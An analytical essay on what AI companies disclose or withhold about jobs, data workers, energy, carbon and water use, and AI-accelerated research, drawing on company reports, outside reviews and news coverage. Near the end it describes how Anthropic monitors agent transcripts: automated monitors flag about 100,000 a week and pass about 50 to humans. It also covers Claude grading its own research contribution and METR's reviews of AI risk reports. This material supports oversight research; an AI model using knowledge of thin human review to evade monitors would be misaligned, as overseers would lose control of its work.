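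According to SIEPR, another research institute at Stanford, Brynjolfsson and his co-authors found no notable fall in entry-level employment before 2024 once they controlled for other causes. AI is a more plausible cause of the falls since then, because by 2024 the models were better and more firms used them. Because the evidence is mixed, an economist at an AI company could have written a fairly reassuring report in 2026 without hiding anything.

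### The dispute at OpenAI

In 2023, OpenAI researchers co-wrote *GPTs are GPTs*, which estimated that about 80 percent of American workers could have at least a tenth of their tasks affected by language models, and about 19 percent could have at least half affected. The paper didn't predict how many people would lose their jobs, but the result was uncomfortable for the company to publish.

Four unnamed people told Wired in December 2025 that OpenAI had become reluctant to publish bad news about the economy, and that this had contributed to at least two departures from its economic research team. One was Tom Cunningham, who left in September 2025. In a farewell message to colleagues, he described a tension between doing serious research and serving as OpenAI's "de facto advocacy arm", according to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research*. Some retellings make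 a more serious charge than a tension between two roles. Futurism's *Closed Book*, for example, describes the team as a "propaganda arm".

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, responded in an internal Slack message soon afterwards. According to Wired, he was not against discussing hard subjects but argued that OpenAI should build solutions as well as raise problems, because it was itself putting AI into the world. Publicly, the company denied the charge and said it had widened the team's scope.

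Kwon's argument works better for chatbots than for jobs. OpenAI could announce how many ChatGPT users showed signs of crisis together with a model that responded to them better. It can't fix unemployment by retraining a model, so an economist who had to wait for a solution might never publish. But the accounts of Kwon's message don't show that OpenAI required economists to wait for one.

The team's place in the company is a more concrete reason for concern. When Miles Brundage left in 2024, partly over limits on publishing, his group's economists moved under the new chief economist, Ronnie Chatterji. By December 2025 Chatterji reported to Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer and a former crisis manager for President Clinton, according to Gizmodo. Even if Lehane never blocks a paper, economists who know that their boss answers to the person who deals with governments may pick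 safer questions.

Nobody has released a paper that Lehane, Chatterji or anyone else blocked. The dispute is decent evidence that the economists were under pressure, but it doesn't show what they would otherwise have published.

### What OpenAI published afterwards

Four months after Wired's report, OpenAI published *The AI jobs transition framework* (Richmond, 2026), which sorts 921 occupations into four groups. In Richmond's analysis, about 18 percent of American jobs are at higher risk of automation in the short term, 24 percent "may see declining employment", 12 percent could grow because of AI, and 46 percent will probably change less. The first two groups contain roughly 62 million jobs. Richmond stresses that the categories are not forecasts of job losses.

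Whether an occupation exposed to AI loses or gains jobs depends largely on how much more of its output people buy when the price falls. Suppose, with invented figures, that AI cuts the time a lawyer needs for each case by 20 percent, and that law firms lower their prices by the same percentage. If clients bring 10 percent more cases, the firms need 1.10 × 0.8 = 0.88 times as many lawyers, a fall of 12 percent. If clients bring 30 percent more, the firms need 1.30 × 0.8 = 1.04 times as many, a rise of 4 percent.

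Richmond didn't have good measurements of this demand response for most occupations, so he used OpenAI's models to estimate it. He also used GPT-5.4 to rate how much each occupation needs a human. His count of the jobs that OpenAI's software puts at risk therefore depends partly on that software's output. Richmond is open about this and calls the demand estimates the least directly observed part of the framework, but an outsider would want to know how many jobs would change groups if those estimates changed.

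Only OpenAI could supply the usage data. In the highest-risk jobs, AI could in theory help with tasks that take up 90 percent of working time, but ChatGPT use covered only about 24 percent. These data come from consumer accounts, so they could miss much of the automation that puts people out of work. A firm that replaced its call centre, for example, would probably pay for a business service or build its own system on an AI model.

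Richmond also found that between early 2024 and early 2026, unemployment rose by 0.3 percentage points in the highest-risk jobs and by 0.6 points in the jobs with less immediate change. He sorted unemployed people by their most recent job, so the comparison can't include a graduate who never found a first job as a bookkeeper. If AI mainly reduces hiring of beginners, this comparison is unlikely to show it.

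OpenAI presented its findings on AI and jobs in gentler terms than its report did. Axios' *New AI jobs risk paper posits less doom and gloom* (2026) covered the report first. OpenAI's web summary, *Modeling an AI jobs transition* (2026), filed under "Global Affairs", describes the 24 percent of jobs that may see declining employment as "likely to reorganize rather than disappear". The softening is slight, since Richmond also labels the group "jobs that will reorganize" and the summary mentions that some activities could need less labour. Still, someone who read only the summary would come away less worried than someone who read the report.

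The company's global affairs staff also used the framework in a newsletter, OpenAI's *AI at Work, Spring 2026* (2026), combining it with a survey of 5,060 people. They reported that workers at higher risk were no more worried about losing their jobs than most others, and that these workers wanted more control over how their employers use AI. In September, OpenAI filed another study under Global Affairs, *How workers are unlocking new ways of working* (2026), about people using AI for tasks outside their usual occupation. This is close to Cunningham's description of real research also being used as advocacy.

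Two studies of Upwork, a website where clients hire freelancers, show how much a study's findings depend on the question it asks. UCLA researchers Siddiq and Zhang followed 49,610 freelancers through more than 2 million contracts between January 2021 and March 2026. SmarterArticles' *Your Expertise Is Now a Commodity* (2026) reports that demand fell by about 7 percent in the kinds of work most exposed to language models. Education, experience and client ratings became worse predictors of who got hired, and the freelancer's hourly rate became a better one.

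OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with Upwork, leads with shifting demand, new combinations of skills, and larger budgets for AI-related projects. These findings could easily be true, but critics want the companies to study people like a translator who has lost half her clients, and she won't appear among AI-related projects.

### Who controls the Economic Research Exchange

OpenAI launched its Economic Research Exchange in June 2026 to let outside economists use its data. It lists 14 projects in the first cohort, led by researchers at universities such as Chicago, Columbia and Berkeley. Anders Humlum, who co-wrote the Danish study, is one of these researchers.

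OpenAI chooses the projects, and its call for proposals listed ten priority questions and said it would judge applications partly by how well they fitted them (OpenAI, 2026). The answers to some of these questions could reflect badly on AI, including which occupations are losing work to it, who is not benefiting, and whether it concentrates markets or changes bargaining power. A company determined to avoid bad news would be unlikely to invite economists to study these questions, although the list of winners doesn't show which proposals OpenAI turned down.

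Each project gets $25,000, plus $7,500 a month for a research assistant. A year-long project would cost $115,000, and all 14 would cost at most about $1.6 million if each ran for a year. Most economists value the data more than the money. The data don't include conversations, which OpenAI says it will not share under any circumstances.

The researchers control the design and analysis of their studies, but they must sign a confidentiality agreement to get the data, show OpenAI their intermediate findings, and publish through an "agreed OpenAI review path". OpenAI says the review is for accuracy, privacy, legal compliance and "appropriate context". The first three are similar to the limits Anthropic set for its outside partners on usage data. The fourth could cover almost anything. For example, if an economist found that heavy users of ChatGPT had stopped hiring graduates, OpenAI could ask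 for several paragraphs about interest rates, and that request might be justified.

The call for proposals doesn't explain who settles disagreements between OpenAI and a researcher, or how long a review can take. A project must produce at least one written output, but an internal memo would count. These terms were preliminary, so the signed contracts may give researchers either more protection or less.

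The researchers have some protection because OpenAI has named them publicly. The longest projects should take 6 to 12 months, so by late 2027 anyone can check which of the 14 have published nothing. A missing paper wouldn't prove that OpenAI had stopped it, since many economics projects fail, but outsiders would know whom to ask. If the avoidance explanation is right, most of the missing papers would be pessimistic ones.

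### Anthropic's warnings and its evidence

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has made much more alarming public predictions than OpenAI's economists. In May 2025 he told Axios that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to between 10 and 20 percent within one to five years.

Amodei's own economists have not found anything like this so far. In March 2026 they reported no systematic rise in unemployment among highly exposed workers since late 2022, but "suggestive evidence" that employers were hiring fewer young people in exposed occupations, according to Rediff's *Anthropic Study* (2026). In August, Anthropic's head of economics, Peter McCrory, wrote that AI had not yet taken people's jobs overall, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *Anthropic：AI没有导致失业率的增加* (2026). He considered this judgement valid for 12 months. McCrory was describing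 the present and Amodei the future, so they don't strictly contradict each other. Still, the economists would probably have chosen a different emphasis if their job were to back up Amodei.

Later studies were more worrying for beginners. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) examined the company's own staff. The junior share of its technical hires fell from 27 percent in early 2025 to 9 percent in 2026, according to another Chinese report, 华尔街见闻's *Anthropic发布内部就业报告* (2026). In an internal survey in April 2026, about a third of machine learning managers and a fifth of software engineering managers said they had hired fewer people because of AI. Anthropic tripled in size over the past year, so it was changing whom it hired rather than cutting jobs. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) reports interviews with people at 58 companies that use Claude,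 who described few layoffs but reduced hiring. A typical employer may use AI much less than these Anthropic customers.

Critics argue that such warnings also serve the company. Saying that Claude can do the work of half a firm's junior staff implies that it is worth a large part of their wages. The timing also encourages suspicion. *The AI boom hits its 'final stages' as Anthropic goes public* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Anthropic was going public in November 2026, when American hiring was stuck near 50,000 jobs a month. Tech Jacks Solutions (2026) notes that the company announced a $200 million fund for research on AI and the economy nine days after confidentially filing for the share sale.

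Amodei has said that he isn't trying to be a "prophet of doom" and wants governments and businesses to have time to adapt, according to Newsday. He also suggested that taxes on "relevant companies" could help pay for a universal basic income, which seems an unlikely proposal if his only aim is to please investors. He made his best-known warning a year before the filing. This doesn't rule out a commercial motive, since he could believe the warning and also benefit from it.

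The criticism does suggest why Anthropic can be open about jobs at little risk to itself. Evidence that AI replaces workers helps sell the company's product, and evidence that AI doesn't replace them gives lawmakers less reason to intervene, so Anthropic has little reason to hide either result. Its openness about jobs is therefore weak evidence that it would be as open about other subjects, such as users who grow dependent on Claude.

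### What Anthropic gives outside researchers

The Anthropic Economic Index, a series of reports on the tasks people bring to Claude, comes with data that outsiders can use. In June 2026, Anthropic (2026) added more detailed results for chats and for the interface that businesses use to build Claude into their own software. The business results are particularly useful for studying automation, and Richmond's consumer data had nothing comparable. The report also gave the first findings from a survey, launched in April, about how AI is changing people's work and opportunities.

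In *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, Edlich and Slok (2026), two economists at the investment firm Apollo, used Anthropic's data to compare 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025. They reported a 6.7 percent decline in real wage growth after 2023 in the occupations that used Claude most, with no detectable effect on employment. The lowest-paid workers did worst, and top earners saw no significant change. The method assumes that wages in both groups of occupations would have moved in parallel without AI, which is a strong assumption for the years after a pandemic. Still, the division-of-labour explanation predicts studies like this one, which is unflattering to Anthropic and did not need its permission. In October 2026, OpenAI released comparable data covering 165 work activities in nearly 100 countries (*ChatGPT's expanding world of work*, 2026).

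In *A research agenda for the Economic Futures Research Fund* (2026), Anthropic asks mainly for trials of possible remedies, such as retraining, longer unemployment insurance, guaranteed jobs and giving citizens a stake in AI's profits. It plans to spend $5 million to $30 million on most projects and at least $1 million on each, so the $200 million fund could support roughly 7 to 40 projects of the usual size. Anthropic says its earlier programme offered grants of $10,000 to $50,000, which could cover a $40,000 analysis of payroll records, but a study that small falls below the main fund's minimum.

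Anthropic wants its partners to publicly share what they learn at key milestones, and the agenda contains no equivalent of OpenAI's review path, although the grant contracts might. Most possible results couldn't hurt the company anyway. For example, the failure of a retraining programme would reflect badly on the programme, not on Anthropic. The main exception is research on how to tax AI, including taxes on computing power, because a workable design could cost Anthropic a lot of money. Whether the fund pays for any such research is worth watching.

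### The people who prepare the training data

AI companies also affect the workers they rely on to develop their products. These workers label images, rate chatbots' answers and screen violent or sexual material, and many work for suppliers in poorer countries. Partnership on AI found that companies discuss the risks to entry-level workers and the skills that employers will want, but have published no research on the abuse of workers or on how they source this labour.

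Outsiders find it much harder to study data workers than American office staff. GIZ, the German government's development agency, found that confidentiality agreements routinely prevent data workers in South Asia, Southeast Asia and sub-Saharan Africa from reporting harm, and that very few of these workers can get suitable help for trauma (GIZ, 2026). Reuel and colleagues conclude that only developers can report authoritatively on the labour behind content moderation, and that developers often give such reporting low priority.

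Some outside audits succeed. Fairwork, a research project that rates working conditions, gave the data supplier Appen 4 out of 10. Fairwork (2025) lists 15 improvements that Appen made after the two began working together, including more mental health support for moderators. But an audit of a supplier doesn't necessarily reveal what its customers pay or how tightly they set deadlines.

AI companies could answer many of these questions without new research methods. Partnership on AI's *Transparency Template* (2024) asks development teams whether they pay data workers a living wage, whether they pay by the task or the hour, and whether pay covers time spent on training and reading instructions. A company should be able to find most of the answers in its contracts and invoices.

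The division-of-labour explanation is weak here, because the companies hold the facts about data work and have not shared them. OpenAI's ten questions and Anthropic's five priorities don't mention data workers either, although both companies accept proposals on other subjects. Sincere concern about catastrophes doesn't explain the neglect of data workers very well, since Anthropic is spending $200 million on how to respond to ordinary layoffs, which aren't a catastrophe. Companies may just be indifferent, as few customers ask who labelled the data. But avoidance fits best, because layoffs are decisions by other employers and studying them can help to sell AI, while research on low pay and trauma among data workers would trace these problems to contracts that the AI companies signed themselves.

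## Energy, carbon and water costs

Companies use electricity to train AI models, including experiments and abandoned versions, and to produce every answer. The resulting carbon emissions depend on the local grid and vary more than fivefold between regions of the United States, according to *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use* (2026), a proposed accounting method for businesses that buy AI services. Many data centres evaporate water to cool their machines, and gas and nuclear power stations also use water for steam and cooling. Making the chips takes energy, water and metals too.

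Outsiders can measure some of this without a company's help. University of Tennessee researchers found that nitrogen dioxide, which can aggravate lung disease, rose sharply near xAI's Colossus 1 data centre in Memphis after the company installed gas turbines there. Ostrovsky (2026) reports this finding in Epoch AI's guide *What you need to know about AI energy use*. But only the company can measure how much electricity its models use per answer, how many answers they give, and how much electricity it used on models it never released. Most of the missing data about chips belong to the manufacturers.

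Estimates made without company data tend to be too high. *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use* cites a 2026 study that found common benchmarks overstate the energy used per answer by 4 to 20 times. These benchmarks often send a chip one prompt at a time, while companies save energy by processing many users' prompts together. If the true figures are usually lower than the public estimates, companies have a reason to publish them.

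### The "Stochastic Parrots" dispute

In 2020, Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's ethical AI team, and Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, wrote a paper with four others about the risks of large language models. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) covered biased training data, neglected alternatives to large models, fluent text that fools people, and environmental costs. For the environmental costs, it relied on a 2019 estimate by Emma Strubell and others that one automated search for a better model design emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide. The average person is responsible for about 5 tonnes a year.

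Jeff Dean, then head of Google's AI research, told staff the paper "didn't meet our bar for publication", according to MIT Technology Review's *We read the paper that forced Timnit Gebru out of Google* (2020). He said its authors gave Google only a day to review it and ignored newer work on making models more efficient and less biased. By his account, Gebru said she would resign unless Google met certain conditions, and Google refused.

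Gebru said Google had fired her. She had asked to negotiate a leaving date after her holiday, but the company cut off her email before she got back. Fortune (2020) reports that her managers objected to a message she sent to an internal email list accusing Google of claiming to support diversity without acting on it.

The draft obtained by MIT Technology Review had 128 references. It mentioned some research on efficiency but argued that these efforts weren't enough. Bender said she was open to adding more references. Nicolas Le Roux, a Google researcher, wrote that the company had always checked his papers for sensitive material and never for the quality of the literature review.

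Dean turned out to have a point about the numbers. In April 2021, he, David Patterson and others published *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training*, which used details of Google's hardware and data centre to cut Strubell's estimate by a factor of 88, to about 3 tonnes. Strubell's estimate had been public since 2019, but Google did not publish its correction until four months after Gebru left, so Bender and Gebru's readers outside the company had no way to know about it in 2020.

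So Google does not seem to have been hiding a damaging figure for this search. The dispute is stronger evidence that its managers would hold back a critical paper by their own staff, though the environmental part may not have been their main objection.

Google's researchers later reported, in *The Carbon Footprint of Machine Learning Training Will Plateau, Then Shrink* (2022), that better models, chips and data centres could cut the emissions from training a model of the same quality 65-fold. The prediction in the title looks wrong so far for the largest models. Ostrovsky writes that the power needed to train a frontier model has roughly doubled every year, because companies have built much bigger models, which has more than cancelled out the savings.

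### Three disclosures in 2025

In the summer of 2025, three companies published figures for the environmental impact of a single AI answer. The first came from OpenAI's Sam Altman, who wrote in a June blog post (quoted in Willison, 2025) that the average ChatGPT query uses about 0.34 watt-hours (Wh) of electricity and 0.000085 gallons (about 0.3 millilitres) of water. He didn't explain how OpenAI had calculated these figures or what they covered.

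Altman's figure also predates GPT-5, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) points out in *Sam Altman gets defensive about AI’s massive electricity usage*. At a summit in India in February 2026, Altman dismissed claims that ChatGPT uses gallons of water per query as "completely untrue, totally insane". His own figure works out to nearly 12,000 queries per gallon. He accepted that questions about AI's energy use were fair.

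In July 2025, the French company Mistral AI published *Our contribution to a global environmental standard for AI*, a life-cycle study meant to cover every stage from making the servers to running the model. Mistral estimated that a 400-token answer (roughly 300 words) produces 1.14 grams of carbon dioxide equivalent and uses 45 ml of water. It worked with a consultancy and the French environmental agency, and two other consultancies reviewed the results. Mistral had to approximate the impact of making the chips because no reliable inventory existed.

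Mistral reported 20,400 tonnes of emissions and 281,000 cubic metres of water for its Large 2 model. It calls these totals the footprint of training but says they also cover 18 months of use, so readers can't separate the two. It proposed requiring companies to publish their training and per-answer figures, but letting them choose whether to publish the share of the total that comes from answering users.

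In August 2025, Google released *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (Elsworth, Huang and colleagues, including Dean and Patterson). The study measured the energy used by the machines that run the Gemini chatbot and divided it by the number of prompts. It put a typical text prompt in May 2025 at 0.24 Wh, about what a television uses in nine seconds. The main AI chips used 0.14 Wh, and the processors and memory beside them used 0.06 Wh. Idle machines kept ready for sudden demand added 0.02 Wh, and cooling and other overheads added another 0.02 Wh.

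Elsworth and colleagues show that Google would have got a lower energy figure, 0.10 Wh, if it had counted only the main chips at the most efficient data centres. They argue that many benchmarks are similarly narrow.

| Source | What it covers | Energy | Carbon | Water |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altman, for OpenAI | "Average" ChatGPT query, method not given | 0.34 Wh | Not given | 0.3 ml |
| Mistral AI | 400-token answer, including making the hardware | Not given | 1.14 g, based on local grids | 45 ml |
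| Elsworth and colleagues, for Google | Median Gemini text prompt | 0.24 Wh | 0.03 g, after clean-power purchases | 0.26 ml, for cooling only |

Nobody can use these figures to tell which chatbot has the lowest environmental impact. Partnership on AI concluded in its 2026 review that companies report environmental impacts in different ways and that standards are crucial. *Environmental Impact of Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) adds that outsiders rarely verify the reports, and proposes mandatory reporting for the largest training runs and services.

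### What a median prompt leaves out

A billion prompts a day at 0.24 Wh each would use 240 megawatt-hours a day, or about 88 gigawatt-hours a year, roughly the electricity use of 8,300 American households. But the 0.24 Wh figure is a median, and multiplying it by the number of prompts gives the right total only if it equals the average, which it probably doesn't for chatbots.

Elsworth and colleagues calculated the average energy per prompt for each model behind Gemini and ranked the models from lowest to highest. They reported the average for the model that handled the day's median prompt in that ranking. A minority of prompts could therefore go to models that use 100 times as much energy without changing the result. The researchers chose the median because a few extreme cases would make an average unrepresentative of what most users do.

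Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, use about 30 times as much energy as standard ones, according to *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use*. If one prompt in ten went to such a model and the rest used 0.24 Wh each, the median would stay at 0.24 Wh, but the average would rise to 0.94 Wh. A billion prompts a day would then use about 342 gigawatt-hours a year instead of 88.

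Google's figure also excludes images, video and AI agents that carry out long tasks. Willison cites one heavy user's estimate that his daily use of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, equals about 4,400 typical queries. This takes about as much energy as running a dishwasher once.

Training is the other large omission. Ostrovsky estimates that a 100-word message to a free chatbot uses about 0.6 Wh, including a share of the energy used to develop the model. That share is hard to calculate because no frontier company discloses how much text a model produces over its lifetime. *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use* gives an example in which training makes up 32 to 56 percent of a customer's emissions, depending on the lifetime output assumed. The final training run is also only part of the work of developing a model. Epoch AI estimates that it took less than a quarter of the spending on research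 compute at OpenAI and two Chinese companies.

By Google's figure for the median Gemini prompt, a billion prompts a day would need a steady supply of only 10 megawatts. Ostrovsky reports that AI computing worldwide was using tens of gigawatts by mid-2026, at least a thousand times as much. Google's figure is useful to someone worried about the energy a simple prompt uses, but it accounts for very little of the electricity that AI companies use.

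### Disputes over carbon and water

Carbon figures depend heavily on whether a company counts the clean power it has paid for. A location-based figure uses the average emissions of the local grid, while a market-based figure accounts for the company's contracts and certificates for renewable electricity. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* quotes Meta's statement that training one of its models caused 1,999 tonnes of location-based emissions and zero market-based emissions.

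Google gave only the market-based figure for Gemini's carbon emissions. Shaolei Ren of the University of California, Riverside, and Alex de Vries-Gao of Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam said it should also have given the location-based figure, in line with the Greenhouse Gas Protocol, an international accounting standard. Calma reported their objections for The Verge in *Google says a typical AI text prompt only uses 5 drops*.

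Readers can estimate the missing location-based figure from Google's average emissions for 2024, which Elsworth and colleagues give as 345 grams per kilowatt-hour by location and 94 grams after clean-power purchases. For 0.24 Wh of electricity, these come to 0.083 and 0.023 grams. Adding 0.010 grams, mostly for making the hardware, gives a location-based total of about 0.09 grams, three times the published total. This assumes that Gemini runs on Google's usual mix of electricity. Mistral's figure is still 12 times this estimate, so the two companies' accounting methods explain only part of the gap.

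Ren calls the location-based figure "the groundtruth". The argument for the market-based figure is that it rewards companies for buying clean power. *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use* recommends publishing both, but neither method measures the extra fossil fuel burned at power stations because a company built a new data centre. Grid averages also miss electricity that data centres generate themselves. About 30 percent of planned American data-centre capacity is due to have its own generators, most of which will burn gas.

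Ren and de Vries-Gao object that Google counted the water used to cool its data centres but not the water used by the power stations that supply them. "They're just hiding the critical information," Ren told The Verge. Calma reports that most of the water a data centre consumes comes from its electricity use. If this is true of Google, a prompt consumes more than twice the 0.26 ml that Google published.

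Google had also compared its 0.26 ml with an earlier estimate from Ren's group of 10 to 50 ml for an answer from GPT-3, a model from 2020. Unlike Google's figure, that estimate included water used at power stations, and Ren considers the comparison misleading. Still, much of the gap is more likely to come from newer models and chips, which need much less electricity for each answer, than from the water used at power stations. To bring Google's figure up to even 10 ml, the power stations would have to use about 37 times as much water as Google's cooling does.

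ITdaily's *Google Juggles Numbers to Minimize Environmental Impact of AI* reports that Google called the California research "flawed" and said it wanted a clear, repeatable way to compare the operational footprint of AI. Google declined to answer The Verge's other questions on the record. The blogger Masley criticises The Verge in *An example of what I consider a misleading article about AI* because he thinks its headline would reinforce a false belief that chatbots add a lot to a person's water use. Even at 50 ml per prompt, 20 prompts would use only a litre.

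Estimates of the water used per text prompt still differed widely in 2026. In June, Free Press Journal's *AI Could Use Water Equal To 1.3 Billion People By 2030* reported a United Nations study's estimate of about 29 ml, more than 100 times Google's figure of five drops. In November, Mukherjee's *Today I learned a single Google Gemini query uses about five drops* (2026) still contrasted Google's figure with researchers' higher estimates.

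Google's water figure also leaves out chip factories. Quiroz-Gutierrez cites a forecast that making data-centre chips will take 29.3 trillion litres of water a year by 2050, up from about 4.1 trillion now. Xylem, one of the two firms behind the forecast, sells water technology.

### Can a division of labour explain the silence?

By December 2025, ten companies in the Foundation Model Transparency Index had disclosed none of the key information on the environmental impact of building their models. They included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and xAI. Google's Gemini study didn't improve its score because it excluded training. Mistral was also one of the ten, despite its July study, perhaps because the index assessed a newer model.

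A division of labour can't explain why companies withhold measurements that only they can make. If they wanted to leave the research to experts on power grids and water, they would publish their electricity use, which would take little staff time, and let those experts do the rest. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026) accounts for every stage of building one language model, and argues that this disproves the claim that such reporting is impractical. It suggests that a company could at least publish one number, such as the ratio of resources used in development to those used in the final training run. The division-of-labour explanation is more plausible for chip-making, where AI companies often lack the data themselves.

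Commercial secrecy is a more reasonable excuse. A rival that knew how much energy OpenAI used for each answer could estimate its costs, and one that knew how much text a model produced could tell how popular it was. But secrecy doesn't justify withholding everything. For example, a competitor would learn little about how the company serves its customers today from the energy used for a single past training run.

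The avoidance explanation fits Google's choice of figures fairly well. The company published a low number for a typical prompt and reported a 33-fold fall in energy per prompt over a year, but left training for later. In a blog post, it still called its method "the most complete view of AI's overall footprint". Google also published less flattering figures in its sustainability report. Calma notes that the emissions Google counts towards its climate goals rose 11 percent in a year and 51 percent since 2019. Those totals cover the whole company, so they don't show how much of the rise came from AI.

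Fear of bad publicity is less convincing as an explanation at companies that publish nothing, because outside estimates are usually higher than the true figures. *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use* gives the example of a business that spends $100,000 a year on a frontier model. It would report 13.4 tonnes of emissions if it estimated them from its spending, but only 3.2 to 4.5 tonnes if the AI company supplied the data. These companies may worry more about their total emissions than about the figure for one answer, or their leaders may not care much either way. Researchers who give priority to preventing catastrophes would also tend to neglect the subject, even where the results would make their employer look good.

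Indifference to environmental disclosure is also common among developers who have much less to lose from it. *Hugging Carbon* (2026) examined more than two million entries on Hugging Face, a website where people share AI models, and found that fewer than 0.2 percent disclosed any environmental footprint.

Google can't claim a lack of interest in its average prompt or a lack of data about it. To find the median, Elsworth and colleagues needed each model's average energy use and number of prompts. They could have quickly calculated the overall average from those figures, and this average would have shown how much the heaviest prompts add.

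## The companies' own part in the AI race

A company's part in the AI race is harder to measure than its electricity use, because the company would have to work out what its rivals would have done without it. Complaints about the race cover three questions: how much AI speeds up a company's own research, how much the company's releases push rivals to hurry, and whether building ever larger models is a sound safety strategy for people who fear them. Companies publish measurements of the first, but their leaders defend their place in the race with essays rather than measurements.

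### How much AI speeds up AI research

In September 2026, Anthropic published three internal measurements: how much of its research and development is done by AI, how well people oversee its AI agents, and how it divides its compute. The company said it wanted to "minimize the gap between what frontier labs know and what the public knows" (Wheatley, 2026, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*).

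*Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家, describes how Anthropic measured the share of its internal AI research and development that Claude leads. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its July work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into 542 broad and narrow categories. Claude looked into how staff did each kind of task, and a separate Claude model graded how far AI had taken over, on a scale from no AI to full autonomy. In August, Claude led about 26 percent of the work, up from under 1 percent in February, but did none of it entirely on its own.

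Claude may overrate or underrate its own contribution. But if the error has stayed about the same, the rise since February is real, even if the 26 percent figure is wrong.

The share of work that AI leads also doesn't measure how much faster research has become. If the 26 percent that AI led had taken no time and the rest had continued at its old pace, Anthropic's research would have been only 1 ÷ 0.74 = 1.35 times as fast. The true speedup could be higher, because Claude at least collaborated on more than 90 percent of the work.

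People check little of this work. Automated monitors flagged about 100,000 transcripts of agents' work a week for a closer look and passed about 50 of them, or one in 2,000, to a human.

METR's outside assessment measured speed more directly. Its researchers spent 11 weeks on Anthropic's internal data, interviewed about 15 employees, and estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times if it includes other companies' models. METR tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the acceleration to help from AI.

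Anthropic's public account of how much AI had sped up its research was a little milder than its private one. In August 2026, it said publicly that the speedup was considerable but that the pace had not yet doubled. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below a twofold speedup. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's main indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

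METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models Anthropic had in July posed little risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. This is a mild case of the softening that the avoidance explanation predicts. However, the public knows about it only because Anthropic showed METR the private version of the report and let METR describe how it differed from the public one.

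METR (2026) was harsher in its May review of Anthropic's previous risk report, from February. It found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey that METR considered too small and crude, and had overlooked the possibility that research could speed up a lot before AI automated all of it.

Researchers also disagree about how much progress speeds up when employees work faster. Anthropic estimated that doubling its overall progress would take roughly ten times the productivity gain it had observed. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* guesses that progress would double if staff worked about five times as fast. If Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model, really had made staff four times as productive, a doubling would be close by Redwood's guess but still far off by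 Anthropic's estimate.

Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that its progress had not sped up significantly, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet…* (2026). Its models' scores on an internal index of abilities had risen at a steady rate. AI wrote most of its production code, but about 88 percent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which DeepMind credited to more compute and organisational investment.

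A month later, DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The apparent contradiction comes partly from different definitions. Anthropic uses "recursive self-improvement" for AI that designs and develops its successor entirely on its own, while the news report uses it for AI that helps scientists do so. AI's help could also grow without moving DeepMind's index off its trend if each advance is harder to find than the last. To settle this, DeepMind would have to publish how much staff time and compute each advance took.

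If the division-of-labour explanation is right, companies will do this research themselves, because only they have the records. The results are also less commercially risky than they might seem. A finding that Claude is speeding up Anthropic's research may alarm lawmakers, but it is also evidence for investors that Claude works. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* calls the Anthropic Institute's research agenda partly "a positioning play" by a company whose brand is built on responsibility.

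### What a release does to rivals

That agenda, which Anthropic published in May 2026, has four parts. The part on the economy includes questions about who adopts AI, what happens to jobs, and whether companies and governments could control how fast AI spreads through each industry. In the part on threats, Anthropic asks whether AI favours attackers over defenders and what hotlines companies and governments would need in a crisis. The part on AI in everyday use covers people's beliefs, critical thinking and behaviour, as well as how to govern AI agents.

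The fourth part, on AI-driven research, comes closest to addressing the AI race. Anthropic asks how to measure the speed of AI development and how to run a "fire drill" for an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems suddenly start improving very fast. It also asks at what points people could slow such an explosion, and whether governments or companies should have the power to do so.

None of the questions in the Institute's agenda is about how Anthropic's own releases affect its rivals. The omission is strange because Anthropic expects the Institute's work to shape its decisions, including how it releases technology. It calls the agenda a living document and invites feedback, so it could still add the question. Google DeepMind had already left race dynamics out of its main safety paper because it considered them a matter for wider governance.

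Anthropic redacted METR's evidence to avoid helping its rivals, so it already acts as though it can speed them up. If a few paragraphs and charts could help rivals, so could a new model that they can buy, test and try to match.

The best-known example is Google's response to ChatGPT. In late 2022, Google declared a "code red" because it feared for its search business (Fortune, 2026). A DeepMind employee said in Axios' *Google's slump in AI race driven in part by low morale* (2026) that Google didn't prioritise coding agents while it raced to defend search. ChatGPT may therefore have sped up Google's work on search but delayed its work on coding agents, and a study that looked only for haste would miss the delay.

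The study would have to estimate when rivals would have reached the same ability without the release. Suppose one company releases a model in January and a rival matches it in June. If the rival would otherwise have reached that ability in September, the release sped it up by three months. If the rival would have done so in June anyway, the release made no difference. Outsiders would see the same five-month gap in both cases.

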